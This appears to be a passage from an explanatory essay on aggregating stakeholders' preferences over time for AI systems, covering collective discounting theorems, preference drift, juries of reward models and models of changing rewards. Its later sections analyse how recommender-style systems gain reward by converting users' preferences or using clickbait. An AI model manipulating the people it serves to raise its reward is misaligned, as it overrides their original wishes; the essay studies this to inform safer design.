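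Even a bet that both sides welcomed may not last. Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob's expected 27 units drop to zero, and he has good reason to demand a new deal. Critch and Russell accept that the arrangement works only if the parties are still willing to honour it after the bets are settled. They leave the more realistic case, in which the parties keep some control over the system, to future work. In the cooperative, five wet days would reduce the B supporters to 12% of the system's weight, but they would still have 40 of the 100 votes at a members' meeting, where they could campaign to replace the system. A guaranteed minimum weight would give them more reason to stay, but it would reduce the expected gain that made the deal attractive.

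### A reversal that nobody wanted

Now suppose the stakeholders have the same beliefs but differ in patience. A discount factor measures patience as the value today of one unit of utility a period from now. One stakeholder has a discount factor of 0.9 and another has 0.5, and the system gives them equal weight.

| Months from now | Value to the patient stakeholder | Value to the impatient stakeholder | Average | Average as a share of the previous month's |
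|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.84 |

Each stakeholder has a constant monthly discount rate, but the rate implied by their average valuation starts high and falls over time. The impatient stakeholder places almost no value on distant months, so the patient one's valuation dominates the average for those months.

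In January, the system plans whether to give both stakeholders 10 units in February or 13.5 units in March. The February option is worth 10 × 0.70 = 7 and the March option 13.5 × 0.53 = 7.16, so the system plans to wait. In February, under the same equal weights, taking 10 units immediately is worth 10 and waiting is worth 13.5 × 0.70 = 9.45, so the system takes the 10 units. It reverses its plan even though the patient stakeholder wanted to wait in both months and the impatient one wanted the 10 units in both.

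An agent that keeps reversing its plans can end up with a result that looks bad from every date. Pitis describes an agent that balances work against play. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5, and a day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Seen from the first day, playing forever is worth 1.00, working forever 3.00, and playing for one day before working forever 3.20. The agent therefore plays on the first day and plans to start work on the second. On the second day the values are the same, so it plays again. It ends up playing forever, which is worth only 1.00.

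### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, showed that the trouble is not peculiar to equal weights, or even to weighted sums. They consider a group that chooses one stream of consumption for all its members, with an amount for each period. Each member values a stream by adding up the utilities of the amounts, discounted at a constant rate. A collective utility function takes the members' discount factors and utility functions and gives every stream a number. The theorem concerns two conditions:

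- **Unanimity:** if every member finds one stream at least as good as another, so does the group, and if every member strictly prefers it, so does the group.
- **Time consistency:** the group's ranking of two streams stays the same if the same amount is added at the front of both, and it does not depend on periods in which the streams are identical.

A smooth (twice continuously differentiable) collective utility function that meets both conditions must be a discounted sum that uses one member's discount factor. If members with the same discount factor always have equivalent utility functions, the group must also rank all streams exactly as one member does. Jackson and Yariv call this dictatorship, although the dictator may be a different member in a group with different preferences.

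Giving the group a constant discount factor between those of its members, such as 0.7, makes it time-consistent but violates unanimity. Suppose a change of plan adds 48 units now, removes 140 next month and adds 100 the month after. The patient stakeholder gains 48 − 126 + 81 = 3 units, and the impatient one gains 48 − 70 + 25 = 3. With a discount factor of 0.7, the group's total is 48 − 98 + 49 = −1, so it rejects a change that both members want. In their proof, Jackson and Yariv construct a change like this for any collective discount factor that matches no member's. Such a change must span at least three periods, because over two periods an average discount factor can satisfy both time consistency and unanimity.

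Majority voting fails in another way. The next table, which uses numbers from one of Jackson and Yariv's examples, shows how much two alternatives to a steady plan are worth to three people with discount factors of 0, 0.5 and 1.

| Plan | Change in months 1, 2 and 3 | Value at 0 | Value at 0.5 | Value at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X | +1, −6, +6 | +1 | −0.5 | +1 |
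| Y | +2, −6, +3 | +2 | −0.25 | −1 |

Two of the three people prefer X to the steady plan, two prefer Y to X, and two prefer the steady plan to Y. Jackson and Yariv proved that such cycles exist whenever three or more people have the same utility function and no majority shares a discount factor. The median member decides the outcome when a group votes on the size of a budget, but the person of middling patience does not always decide votes between streams.

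### Keeping to a plan by changing the weights

Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, argue that the theorem rules out less than it seems to. They separate three properties:

- **Time consistency**, in their narrower sense, means that a plan that is best today is still best tomorrow.
- **Time invariance** means that the group ranks possible futures in the same way whatever the date.
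- **Stationarity** means that, on any given date, postponing two options equally does not change which one the group prefers.

Any two of these imply the third. Jackson and Yariv's condition combines stationarity with time invariance. A group that takes account of members with different discount factors can't be stationary, as the choice between 10 and 13.5 units showed. It must therefore give up time invariance or time consistency, but it can keep one of them. If it keeps its weights fixed, it will sometimes abandon its plans. To stick to its plans, it must multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor every period:

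weight after t periods = starting weight × (discount factor)^t

The system can then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. Before rescaling, the patient stakeholder's weight in February is 0.9 and the impatient one's is 0.5. Taking 10 units now scores 10 × (0.9 + 0.5) = 14, and waiting for 13.5 scores 13.5 × (0.81 + 0.25) = 14.31. The system waits, as it planned to in January.

Pitis reached the same formula for AI systems that learn from rewards. Such systems usually have a Markovian reward function, which depends only on the current state and action. He proved that no Markovian combination of the stakeholders' rewards can meet four conditions for every set of discount factors: it must follow expected utility, keep plans consistent over time, give every stakeholder some influence and be indifferent whenever all of them are. The proof uses options between which the patient stakeholder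 is indifferent but the impatient one is not. The group's preference between them must then match the impatient stakeholder's, so the group must discount at that stakeholder's rate. Swapping the two stakeholders shows that the group must also discount at the patient one's rate, which is impossible if the rates differ.

His fix adds one number per stakeholder to the state to track how far that person's weight has moved. With constant discount factors, tracking elapsed time would be enough, because the weights depend on nothing else. Unlike in perpetual voting, the impatient stakeholder's weight therefore falls every period, whether or not any decision has favored them.

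Some evidence suggests that real groups adjust their weights. Jackson and Yariv ran laboratory experiments in which subjects chose streams for other people, with three colours of token representing three periods. About three quarters of the subjects favoured the present more strongly when the choice was immediate, and fewer than 2% were consistent in Jackson and Yariv's sense. In *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, an earlier version of their argument, Millner and Heal (2016) reply that every choice in the experiments was a one-off. The results are strong evidence against stationarity, but testing whether people abandon their plans would require asking them again after the first period had passed. Millner and Heal also cite a study of household spending by Adams and colleagues (2014), which rejected a model with fixed weights and one shared discount factor but found considerable support for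 one in which weights change over time.

### What the impatient stakeholder gives up

The patient stakeholder's share of the weight rises from 50% to 64% after one month, 76% after two and 95% after five. In January, the system would give up 10 units now only for more than 14.3 units a month later. After five months, it would accept anything above 11.4. The impatient stakeholder's preferences have not changed, but they now have little effect.

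In January, this may be a reasonable bargain, because the impatient stakeholder values a unit in June at only 3% of a unit in January. But the preferences held in January then determine what happens in every later period. Pitis links this to a known result in economics called first-period dictatorship.

Millner and Heal defend weights that change over time with a story about twins. Ada, who is impatient, and Bertha, who is patient, inherit a fortune in equal shares at age 60. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of hers and Bertha has saved. A planner who gave them equal weight at every date would then give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Most people would think this unfair to Bertha, because Ada has already had her share.

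That defence depends on the impatient person having benefited early. In Pitis's example, play gets the first day, and with it half the value it could get from playing forever (0.5 out of 1.00), before work takes over. In the choice between February and March, the impatient stakeholder gets no early benefit because the system waits against their wishes, yet their weight still falls. A designer who adopts changing weights would therefore need to check whether the early decisions favoured the people whose influence will shrink.

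The twins are also the same two people throughout. Millner and Heal contrast them with a nation that finds enough oil to last for generations, where the citizens alive at any time decide how much to extract. They think fixed weights describe what is likely to happen in that case, because past and future citizens have no say, but they don't claim that this would be fair. An AI system with changing membership is more like the oil case, because someone who joins in June never had the extra influence that impatient members supposedly had in January.

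Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, which pulls the weights back towards their starting values:

new weight = η × (old weight × own discount factor / group's discount factor) + (1 − η) × starting weight

Setting η to 1 gives the full repair, and setting it to 0 keeps the weights fixed. Suppose η is 0.9, both starting weights are 1, and the group's discount factor is 0.9, the same as the patient stakeholder's. The patient stakeholder's weight stays at 1 and the impatient one's falls towards 0.2, so the patient share levels off at about 83%. The system still waits in February, but only narrowly, by 16.2 to 16.

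The compromise also lets later preferences affect the plan. In one of Pitis's calculations, the agent gradually comes to value play once every ten days instead of every day. With η at 1, it plays once and then works forever, a plan worth 3.200 by the first day's preferences. With η at 0.9, it plays once, works for 14 days and then plays every tenth day, which is worth 3.105. The second plan is worth about 3% less to the first day's decision-maker, but it gives the later ones the occasional day of play they want.

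The result depends heavily on the group's discount factor, which the theorem does not specify. If the factor were 0.7 instead of 0.9 in the two-stakeholder example, the patient stakeholder's weight would grow by more than 15% a period, and the impatient stakeholder's share would still shrink towards zero. Pitis regards this choice as a question of values and does not answer it.

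## Preference drift and how a system can track it

The rules so far assume that people keep the same preferences, even when their weights change. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists this among the assumptions designers make when they align an AI system with a person's reward function. Suppose the cooperative surveys its 100 members every January. In the first survey 60% prefer programme A, and a year later 45% do. A system that follows the majority would now switch to B. But the drop has at least five possible explanations, and under one of them the members' preferences have not changed.

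### Five explanations for one survey result

| Explanation | What has changed | A sign of it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Members have found out something about the programmes, such as A's true cost | Members who had not heard the news move the same way once they hear it |
| Adaptation to circumstances | Members' lives are different, for example because of new working hours | Members give their old answer when asked what they would want on their old hours |
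| Reflection | Members have thought again about what matters to them, without new facts or circumstances | Members reject their earlier answer when they see it, and can say why |
| Turnover | Some members have left and others have joined | Members who were there in both years have not changed their answers |
| A changed sample | Different members have returned the survey | Members who did not reply this time still hold their old views |

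Turnover can produce the whole shift without anyone changing their mind. If 20 A supporters leave and 20 people join, of whom 5 prefer A and 15 prefer B, the split goes from 60–40 to 45–55. The system should then switch to B, because most of the cooperative's members now prefer it.

The same figure can appear when all 100 members have stayed and none have changed their views. If 30% of the A supporters and 55% of the B supporters return the second survey, the managers receive 18 forms for A and 22 for B, which is 45% for A. Switching would be a mistake in this case. The managers could discover this by telephoning some of the people who didn't reply. They could also reweight the forms, counting each of the 18 as 3.3 former A supporters and each of the 22 as 1.8 former B supporters, which restores the 60–40 split. Reweighting works only if the people who didn't reply have changed their minds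 no more than the people who replied.

Learning, adaptation and reflection are harder to tell apart. People may misremember why their preferences changed, and the causes can overlap. For example, someone with new working hours may also have discovered that A often runs late. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. If so, someone can change a preference by weighing the same reasons differently, without any accompanying change in facts or circumstances. The system may also cause any of these changes, for example when members learn only about the programme it keeps picking.

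Some people who appear to change their minds are forming an opinion for the first time. *Network Preference Dynamics using Lattice Theory* (Riess, Henselman-Petrusek and colleagues, 2023) models people who revise their preferences after hearing those of their neighbours. A person's ranking can have gaps, so the model distinguishes someone who has never compared B with C from someone who finds them equally good. In one version, people collect the comparisons that enough of their neighbours share and add whatever follows from them, so A over B and B over C give A over C. If the collection contains both A over B and B over A, the result is indifference. Riess and colleagues prove that these exchanges have stable end points and give a condition under which people reach one. A survey with no "undecided" box would hide the gaps. Someone with no view might tick B one year and C the next, and the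 system would record a reversal.

### Making the preference profile the state

A system that knew how preferences change could plan for drift instead of waiting for the next survey. *Dynamic Social Choice with Evolving Preferences* (Parkes and Procaccia, 2013) models such a system as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action earns a reward and moves the world from one state to another with known probabilities. The state is the preference profile, meaning every member's current ranking of the options, and the action is the option the system picks. Each member has a transition model, which gives the probability of each possible new ranking, given the member's current ranking and the option just picked. The paper's running example is MoveOn, an American advocacy group with millions of members, where campaigning for one cause can change which cause the members want next.

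A policy in this model assigns an option to every possible profile, as a voting rule does. The system can therefore search for the voting rule with the highest expected reward over time, discounting later rewards. The reward might be 1 when the system picks an option that beats every other in head-to-head votes, and 0 otherwise.

Maximising reward alone can produce a voting rule that ignores members' preferences. For example, if a designer sets a reward for every month in which A wins, the best policy always picks A. Parkes and Procaccia therefore let the designer impose conditions from voting theory. One forbids the system from picking an option if there is another that every member prefers. A second requires it to pick the Condorcet winner if one exists. Others require that every option can win under some profile of preferences, or that no member is a dictator.

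Their main results concern computation. With three programmes there are six possible rankings, so 100 members have 6^100 (about 6.5 × 10^77) possible profiles. But if all members share one transition model, and the reward doesn't depend on who holds which ranking, the system only needs to track how many members hold each ranking. That leaves about 97 million cases. Parkes and Procaccia proved that, under each of the conditions above, the time needed to find the best policy grows only polynomially with the size of the group if the number of options and the number of member types are fixed. If the policy must allow every option to win, or must prevent any one member from dictating the outcome, the best policy may depend on the starting profile, so the designer has to specify one.

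The transition models must come from outside the method. Parkes and Procaccia suggest sorting members into a few types, such as "moderate" and "progressive", and refining the types over time. Their model also assumes that, once the system has picked an option, each member's ranking changes independently of everyone else's, so it leaves out the persuasion between members that the network model includes. And because the policy depends only on the current profile, it can't make up for past losses the way perpetual voting rules do.

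Kulkarni and Neth (2020), in *Social Choice with Changing Preferences*, replace the rankings with utilities and place conditions on the reward instead of the policy. The reward must follow unanimous preferences, satisfy a version of Arrow's independence condition that uses utilities, and not depend on which person has which utilities. Its ranking of the options must also stay the same if everyone's utilities are multiplied by the same positive number, or if one person's utilities all rise by the same amount. They proved that a reward function meets these conditions exactly when it ranks the options in every profile by the sum of utilities. They propose that a good policy maximises the expected discounted total of such rewards.

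A policy of this kind can pick something that nobody currently wants. Suppose every member gets 5 units a month from A and 4 from B. If the system picks B once, everyone will get 8 units a month from either programme from then on. If it keeps picking A, these values will stay at 5 and 4. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, A forever is worth 5 / 0.1 = 50 units to each member, while starting with B is worth 4 + 0.9 × 80 = 76. The long-run policy therefore picks B, although all 100 members currently prefer A.

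Parkes and Procaccia would forbid this choice, because members would be outraged if their organisation passed over an option they unanimously preferred. Kulkarni and Neth reply that the ban makes sense for a sequence of votes but not when the aim is long-run welfare. Their case is strong if a month of B teaches members to enjoy both programmes, since informed members would probably choose that month themselves, but weaker if it merely makes members easier to please.

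The reply also adds 8 units from the members' later selves to 4 from their present ones, and the conditions on the reward don't justify that sum. They restrict only how the reward ranks options within a single profile, so someone still has to decide how satisfaction under one set of preferences compares with satisfaction under another. For example, a reward equal to the sum of utilities in most profiles, but twice the sum whenever most members prefer A, would meet every condition and could lead to a different plan.

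### A jury that changes with the population

Both planning models assume that someone knows how preferences will change. Freedman's Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment, a method for updating an AI system without the expense of repeating the original training, needs only fresh data once preferences have changed.

The method uses a large set of comparisons from many people to learn a small number of shared reward components. Each component scores an answer on one dimension along which people differ, and a personal reward model is a list of weights, one for each component. In the experiments, Freedman set the components by hand to six moral concerns from a psychological questionnaire. The next table uses her numbers for two typical simulated people and two answers to the question of whether the law should punish blasphemy. One answer is yes, because blasphemy defiles the whole community, and the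 other is no, because words don't harm anyone's body or property.

| Concern | Weight, 16th-century traditionalist | Weight, 21st-century progressive | Rating of "yes" | Rating of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.5 | 1.2 | −1 | 1 |
| Equality | −1.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Proportionality | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Loyalty | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Authority | 1.2 | −0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| Purity | 1.2 | −0.6 | 2 | −1 |

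Multiplying each weight by the rating and adding the results gives the traditionalist's scores, 3.9 for "yes" and −1.7 for "no". The progressive's scores are −2.6 for "yes" and 3.0 for "no".

When the system answers a question, a language model writes several candidate answers. Each personal reward model on a jury ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Doubling all of a reward model's weights would leave its ranking the same, so people with stronger preferences get no extra influence.

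Freedman's main rule is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places and passes its ballots to the voters' next choices. She chose it because language models often produce near-copies of the same answer. Suppose 16 of 30 jurors prefer both versions of an answer to a rival, with 9 ranking one version first and 7 the other, while the remaining 14 jurors rank the rival first. The rival would win a plurality vote with 14 first places. Instant-runoff voting instead removes the version with 7 first places and passes its ballots to the version with 9, which wins by 16 to 14.

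As preferences change, the developers ask new people a small selection of the original questions. They keep the components fixed and fit only the new people's weights, six numbers per person in this case. These people then join the pool of jurors. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to fit one person's weights.

### Juries from three centuries

To test the method, Freedman simulated people from three centuries. She made the 16th-century population 75% traditionalists and 25% reformists, the 20th half traditionalists and half liberals, and the 21st 70% progressives and 30% conservatives. Models fitted to 20 comparisons from each person ordered 86% to 91% of answer pairs the same way as the true models. Juries of 30 then voted on answers about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. For each question and type of jury, Freedman drew 200 random juries and recorded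 which answer won most often under plurality, the Borda count, instant-runoff voting and Copeland. The numbers in the table identify the candidate answers.

| Question | 16th-century jury | 20th-century jury | 21st-century jury | Mixed jury, plurality and instant runoff | Mixed jury, Borda and Copeland |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Marriage | 4 | 6 | 9 (Borda: 1) | 4 | 6 |
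| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 9 (Borda and Copeland: 4) | 3 | 3 |

All four rules produced the same answer in 7 of the 9 single-century cases, but in only 1 of the 3 mixed cases. On gender equality and marriage, the two rules that count first places produced the 16th-century answer for the mixed jury, and the other two produced the 20th-century answer. This is probably because the 16th-century jurors agreed with one another most, so their first places went to the same answer, while more of the other jurors could accept the 20th-century answer as a compromise.

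Freedman's figures give only weak support to her suggestion that the voting rule may matter more when jurors come from different periods. Among the single-century juries, the rules disagreed only for the 21st century, where they agreed on one question in three, the same as for the mixed jury. Yet the 21st-century jurors ranked the answers fairly similarly, with an average correlation of 0.40 to 0.50. The 20th-century jurors' rankings were barely related, with correlations below 0.10, and the rules agreed on all three questions. Some of the mixed jury's results were also unstable. The instant-runoff winner on marriage won in only 41% of the 200 draws.

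The mixed juries do show a practical danger in keeping old jurors in the pool forever, though. Their votes can select an answer that no current member would choose.

### How many periods of jurors to keep

Freedman's remedy is a sliding window. In every period the system recruits new jurors and drops any who joined before the window began. A longer window makes the jury larger but less current. She proved an upper limit on the resulting tracking error, which is the distance between the preferences a system acts on and those its stakeholders hold now.

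To measure that distance, picture each person's weights as an arrow of length 1. Two people are as far apart as the tips of their arrows, so the distance runs from 0 to 2. The distance between two groups is the smallest average distance anyone can achieve by matching the members of one group with members of the other. If the population never moves further than a fixed amount, the drift, in one period, then:

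tracking error ≤ estimation + sampling + (window − 1) × drift / 2

Estimation error is the average distance between jurors' fitted weights and their true ones. Sampling error comes from using a limited number of jurors to represent the whole population over the window. Staleness error comes from including jurors from earlier periods. This period's jurors are up to date, last period's can be out of date by one period's drift, and the oldest can be out of date by (window − 1) times that drift. The average of these maximums is half the largest. The total error is at most the sum of the three errors, because the direct distance between two groups is never more than the length of a detour through others.

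Suppose the drift is 0.02 per period, which turns the arrows by about one degree, and the system recruits 100 jurors per period. For illustration, let the sampling term be (window × 100)^(−1/5). We can leave the estimation term out of the comparison because it does not consistently rise or fall with the window.

| Window | Sampling | Staleness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.398 | 0 | 0.398 |
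| 3 | 0.320 | 0.020 | 0.340 |
| 5 | 0.289 | 0.040 | 0.329 |
| 6 | 0.278 | 0.050 | 0.328 |
| 10 | 0.251 | 0.090 | 0.341 |
| 20 | 0.219 | 0.190 | 0.409 |

The best window is five to six periods, but the total changes little between three and ten, so a designer needn't find the exact optimum. The drift rate matters much more, since the best window would be about 38 periods at a drift of 0.002 per period and only two at 0.1.

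The sampling formula is a rough guide because the result Freedman relies on gives a rate of improvement, not an exact size. With six components, the result covers exponents slightly closer to zero than −1/5, which is the limiting case. Doubling the sampling term would move the best window to about ten periods.

### Where the guarantee runs out

The formula assumes that drift has a known upper limit. If a scandal moves the population by 0.5 in one period, five sixths of a six-period jury will date from before it, so staleness could reach 0.42 and would take another five periods to clear. Developers would also struggle to measure ordinary drift. With 100 jurors a period, the illustrative sampling error is about 20 times the assumed drift, so two successive juries could look quite different even if nobody's preferences had changed.

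Jurors must also be drawn at random from the current population. If B supporters are keener to serve, as in the survey with 18 and 22 replies, the jury will overrepresent them whatever window is used. The formula does not distinguish between people who change their preferences and people who are replaced by others with different ones. That is harmless if the only aim is to match the current population, but it matters to anyone who thinks the two should be treated differently.

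Even a small tracking error can change a decision. In a cooperative split 51–49, two misjudged members are enough to reverse the result.

The fixed components are a more serious weakness, because they can't represent a new moral concern. Suppose people come to care about animal suffering, and two answers have the same ratings on care, equality and the other four concerns but differ in how they treat animals. Every juror's model will give the two answers the same score, whatever its weights. The tracking error could still be zero, because Freedman defines a person's true preferences as the closest match the existing components allow. Reusing the original questions makes this gap harder to spot, since they may not mention animals. Developers could look for the gap by asking new people new questions and checking how well the fitted models predict the answers. If the predictions get worse from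 one period to the next, the components probably need retraining, which the method was meant to avoid.

The experiments can't show how common such gaps are. Freedman set each century's weights by hand, assuming broadly that people in earlier periods cared more about loyalty, authority and purity and less about equality. Psychologists have validated the six concerns across present-day populations but not across time. The simulated preferences and the fitted models were both built from these six concerns, so the 86% to 91% agreement shows that the fitting works when the components are right. Freedman plans to use historical polls and survey archives in future work. The sliding window is supported by a proof but hasn't been tested in an experiment yet.

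### Following change or predicting it

A system that tracks changing preferences always lags somewhat behind them. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, argue that such tracking also tends to reinforce the status quo, and that AI systems should learn to anticipate moral progress. Using texts dating from 1221 to 2022, they trained 18 language models, two for each of nine centuries, as stand-ins for the people of the time. They then compared the models' values along 19 dimensions.

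One test, PG-Follow, measures how closely an AI system matches the values of the current century. Another, PG-Predict, gives extra credit for matching later centuries. The simplest of the methods tested is to retrain the system on each century's preferences as they arrive. Extrapolative methods instead train it on a forecast. For example, if support for B has risen from 38 to 42 to 47 members, a first-order forecast continues the latest rise of 5 and gives 52. A second-order forecast also continues the acceleration and gives 53.

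The next table shows the better PG-Predict score from two variants of each method. Qiu and colleagues combined the methods with reinforcement learning from human feedback and with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

| Method | With reinforcement learning | With direct preference optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Following | 23.3 | 31.7 |
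| First-order forecast | 27.2 | 31.3 |
| Second-order forecast | 29.5 | 30.1 |

A method that makes no predictions scored highest on a test of prediction. Forecasts did help with reinforcement learning, but in that setting the second-order method also scored best on PG-Follow, where looking ahead should be no advantage. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to stability, because some of the other runs damaged the model's ability to follow instructions. They call the results exploratory, and they found that their historical models reflected changes in values only to a limited extent.

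Better models would not remove every difficulty. There is only one human history to learn from, and nine centuries give nine data points. The texts are almost all in English. PG-Predict rewards similarity to later centuries, so it counts whatever came later as progress. A forecast built from past preferences, like a system with fixed components, can strengthen or weaken existing concerns but can't produce a new one. Qiu and colleagues suggest that AI systems might help fill this gap by assisting with moral philosophy.

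Freedman's method adapts only to changes that have already happened, so nobody has to decide which direction counts as progress. In the cooperative, where 47 members now prefer B, it would keep picking A for another month. A forecasting system would switch to B immediately, against the wishes of 53 members. If the trend then stopped, the system would have overruled a majority because of a change that never happened. For a monthly programme, a month's delay does little harm. A forecast would be more useful if the cooperative were buying equipment to last ten years, but it would have to predict preferences much further ahead.

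## Systems that change the preferences they serve

A system that picks the cooperative's programme every month affects what members experience, learn and get used to, and so what they want next. Tracking and forecasting both leave out this effect because they treat preference change as something that happens outside the system. A system that plans several months ahead may score better by changing members' preferences than by adapting to them. Parkes and Procaccia's model lets the system's choices alter members' rankings, but it does not separate the changes the system causes from those that would have happened anyway.

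### A decision process in which rewards can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the Markov decision process to people whose evaluations change. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts, written (S, Θ, A, T, R_θ):

- S is the set of possible states of the outside world.
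- Θ is the set of possible states of the person. Each state θ includes whatever affects how they judge an outcome, such as preferences, beliefs and mood.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′ after action a.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that the person, when in state θ, assigns to that step.

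A step in a DR-MDP can have several rewards, unlike a step in an ordinary Markov decision process, because the same person may judge the same month differently before and after changing their mind. The designer therefore has to decide which judgement counts for each step. Adding θ to the state does not settle this choice, although adding a record to the state was enough to make fairness over time an ordinary planning problem.

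Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to make it. One of them, real-time reward, scores each step by the person's preferences at that moment:

U = R_θ0(step 0) + R_θ1(step 1) + … + R_θ(H−1)(step H−1)

H is the horizon, the number of steps over which the system optimises. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. The model describes one person, but Carroll and colleagues suggest that the changing rewards could also represent a group's changing aggregate preferences. In the cooperative, θ would be the preference profile and the reward could be the number of satisfied members.

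### Influence measured against doing nothing

To define influence, Carroll and colleagues compare a system with an inaction policy, which always takes a "do nothing" action. The person's path is the sequence of states they pass through, θ0 to θ(H−1). A policy influences the person if

P(path | policy) ≠ P(path | inaction policy)

The right-hand side is the no-action baseline. Because the comparison covers the whole path, a system that only speeds up or prevents a change still counts as influencing people. Suppose ten A supporters would have moved to B if the system had done nothing, but they stay with A because of what it did. The split is 60–40 in both January and December, but the system has influenced ten members.

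An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences people. This definition includes influence that is only a side effect. For example, if a designer rewards a system only for acting unpredictably, the best policy is to act at random. If those actions change people's preferences, the objective creates an incentive to influence them, even though the change doesn't increase the system's reward. Some earlier definitions were narrower and required the system to benefit from controlling preferences. Neither kind of definition implies that the influence is harmful, since people use tutors and therapy chatbots partly because they want to change.

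The baseline can be hard to define as well as to observe. In the earlier example, support for A rose to 70 members but would have reached only 64 without the system. Suppose the figure of 64 assumes that the managers would have chosen the programmes themselves, and that with no programmes at all support would have been 58. The system's influence is then 6 members if the baseline is the managers' choice and 12 if it is no programmes. For a news recommender, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as the do-nothing option, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

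### When a push pays for itself

Their main example concerns Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. Showing him some scores −100 on that step but turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Each later showing scores +100, because Bob now wants them. Under real-time reward, the running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, so influencing Bob gives a positive total from the third step. Leaving him alone would have to score more than 33 a step to beat this over three steps, and more than 80 a step over ten.

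Bob originally wanted the system never to show him such material, even if he became a believer, but as a believer he wants the system to always show it to him. Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous because no policy is best by both sets of preferences.

A defender of real-time reward might reply that −100 is too small a penalty for the first push, and that the penalty should grow with the horizon if the original Bob truly dreads years as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues answer that the later Bob could then raise his numbers too, and the two would keep escalating to outweigh each other. Annotators create the same problem when they misreport preferences to sway a vote, but here the conflict is between one person's earlier and later selves.

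A system that serves a group has the same opportunity. In an invented example, the system satisfies 60 members a month if it picks A every month. It could instead spend the first two months on a version of A designed to win over B supporters. This version satisfies only 50 members a month, but it converts 20 B supporters, so A satisfies 80 members a month from the third month on.

| Horizon in months | Total if the system keeps picking A | Total if it converts 20 members first |
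|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 |
| 2 | 120 | 100 |
| 3 | 180 | 180 |
| 4 | 240 | 260 |
| 12 | 720 | 900 |

After three months, the total with conversion equals the total without it, and by the end of the year it is 180 higher. Judged by the members' January preferences, however, the plan satisfies 50 of them for two months and 60 for ten, a total of 700, which is 20 less than if the system had left everyone alone. The programme is no better after the conversion, so the whole gain comes from the change in the people who judge it.

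### Why long horizons favour influence

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their theorem covers a person with two possible reward functions, in a world with finitely many states and no chance events. The person moves from the original function to the other only if the system takes a particular influence action, and can never move back. Let r_after be the average reward per step that some policy achieves in the long run once the person has changed. Let r_before be the highest long-run average that the system can achieve without changing them. If, for some positive ε,

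r_after − r_before > ε

then real-time reward creates an incentive to influence the person at every sufficiently long horizon.

In the proof, the system needs a fixed number of steps to bring about the change, so the reward it gives up along the way is limited. After that, it gains more than ε a step on average, so for a long enough horizon the influencing policy has a higher total reward than every policy that leaves the person alone. In the cooperative, the averages are 80 and 60, and the difference between the two totals is 20H − 60, which is positive for any horizon H above three months.

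The theorem assumes that the change is permanent, but the system can gain from influence even when the change is temporary. Suppose the 20 converts return to B after two months, and the system then spends another two months winning them back. Each four-month cycle satisfies 50, 50, 80 and 80 members, an average of 65 a month, which is still more than 60. If the converts returned after one month, the average would be exactly 60 and the system would gain nothing.

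Patience has much the same effect as a long horizon. If the cooperative's system plans over an infinite horizon but discounts later months, permanent conversion is worthwhile when its monthly discount factor is above about 0.58. A system with the patient stakeholder's factor of 0.9 would convert the 20 members, while one with the impatient stakeholder's 0.5 would not.

The theorem does not specify a length for the "sufficiently long" horizon, which may be longer than any that developers use. It also describes optimal policies, which a real system may fail to find.

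### When a short horizon rewards influence

Some ways of influencing users increase engagement only in the short run. In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a misleading headline gets more engagement than ordinary news today, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations and less engaged later. As an invented illustration, ordinary news might score 5 and clickbait 8 with a trusting user, but both score 1 once the user loses trust. A system that considers only the next step picks clickbait. Over three steps, starting with clickbait gives 8 + 1 + 1 = 10, while three steps of ordinary news give 15.

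Even the longer-horizon system can gain from using clickbait at the final step. Choosing news twice and then clickbait gives 18, because the lost trust has no later effect. A system that replans at every step always has further steps ahead of it, so it keeps choosing news. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

A longer horizon can therefore remove one kind of influence and introduce another. It also lets a system discover kinds of influence that take many steps, such as building a habit. In one of Carroll and colleagues' constructed examples, influencing a person gives a reward of −10 a step for two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero, while leaving the person alone gives 1 a step. Influence is the best plan for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, but not for shorter or longer ones.

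Developers can also lengthen a system's horizon without meaning to. A recommender may choose each video by predicting how long the user will watch over the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. That prediction depends on what happens after the current video. Each time developers retrain the predictor on data from the latest version of the system, the system takes better account of later effects. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as explicit long-term optimisation. A system that picks each month's programme by predicted membership renewals in December is likewise optimising over the rest of the year.

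### Why a less diverse group is easier to satisfy

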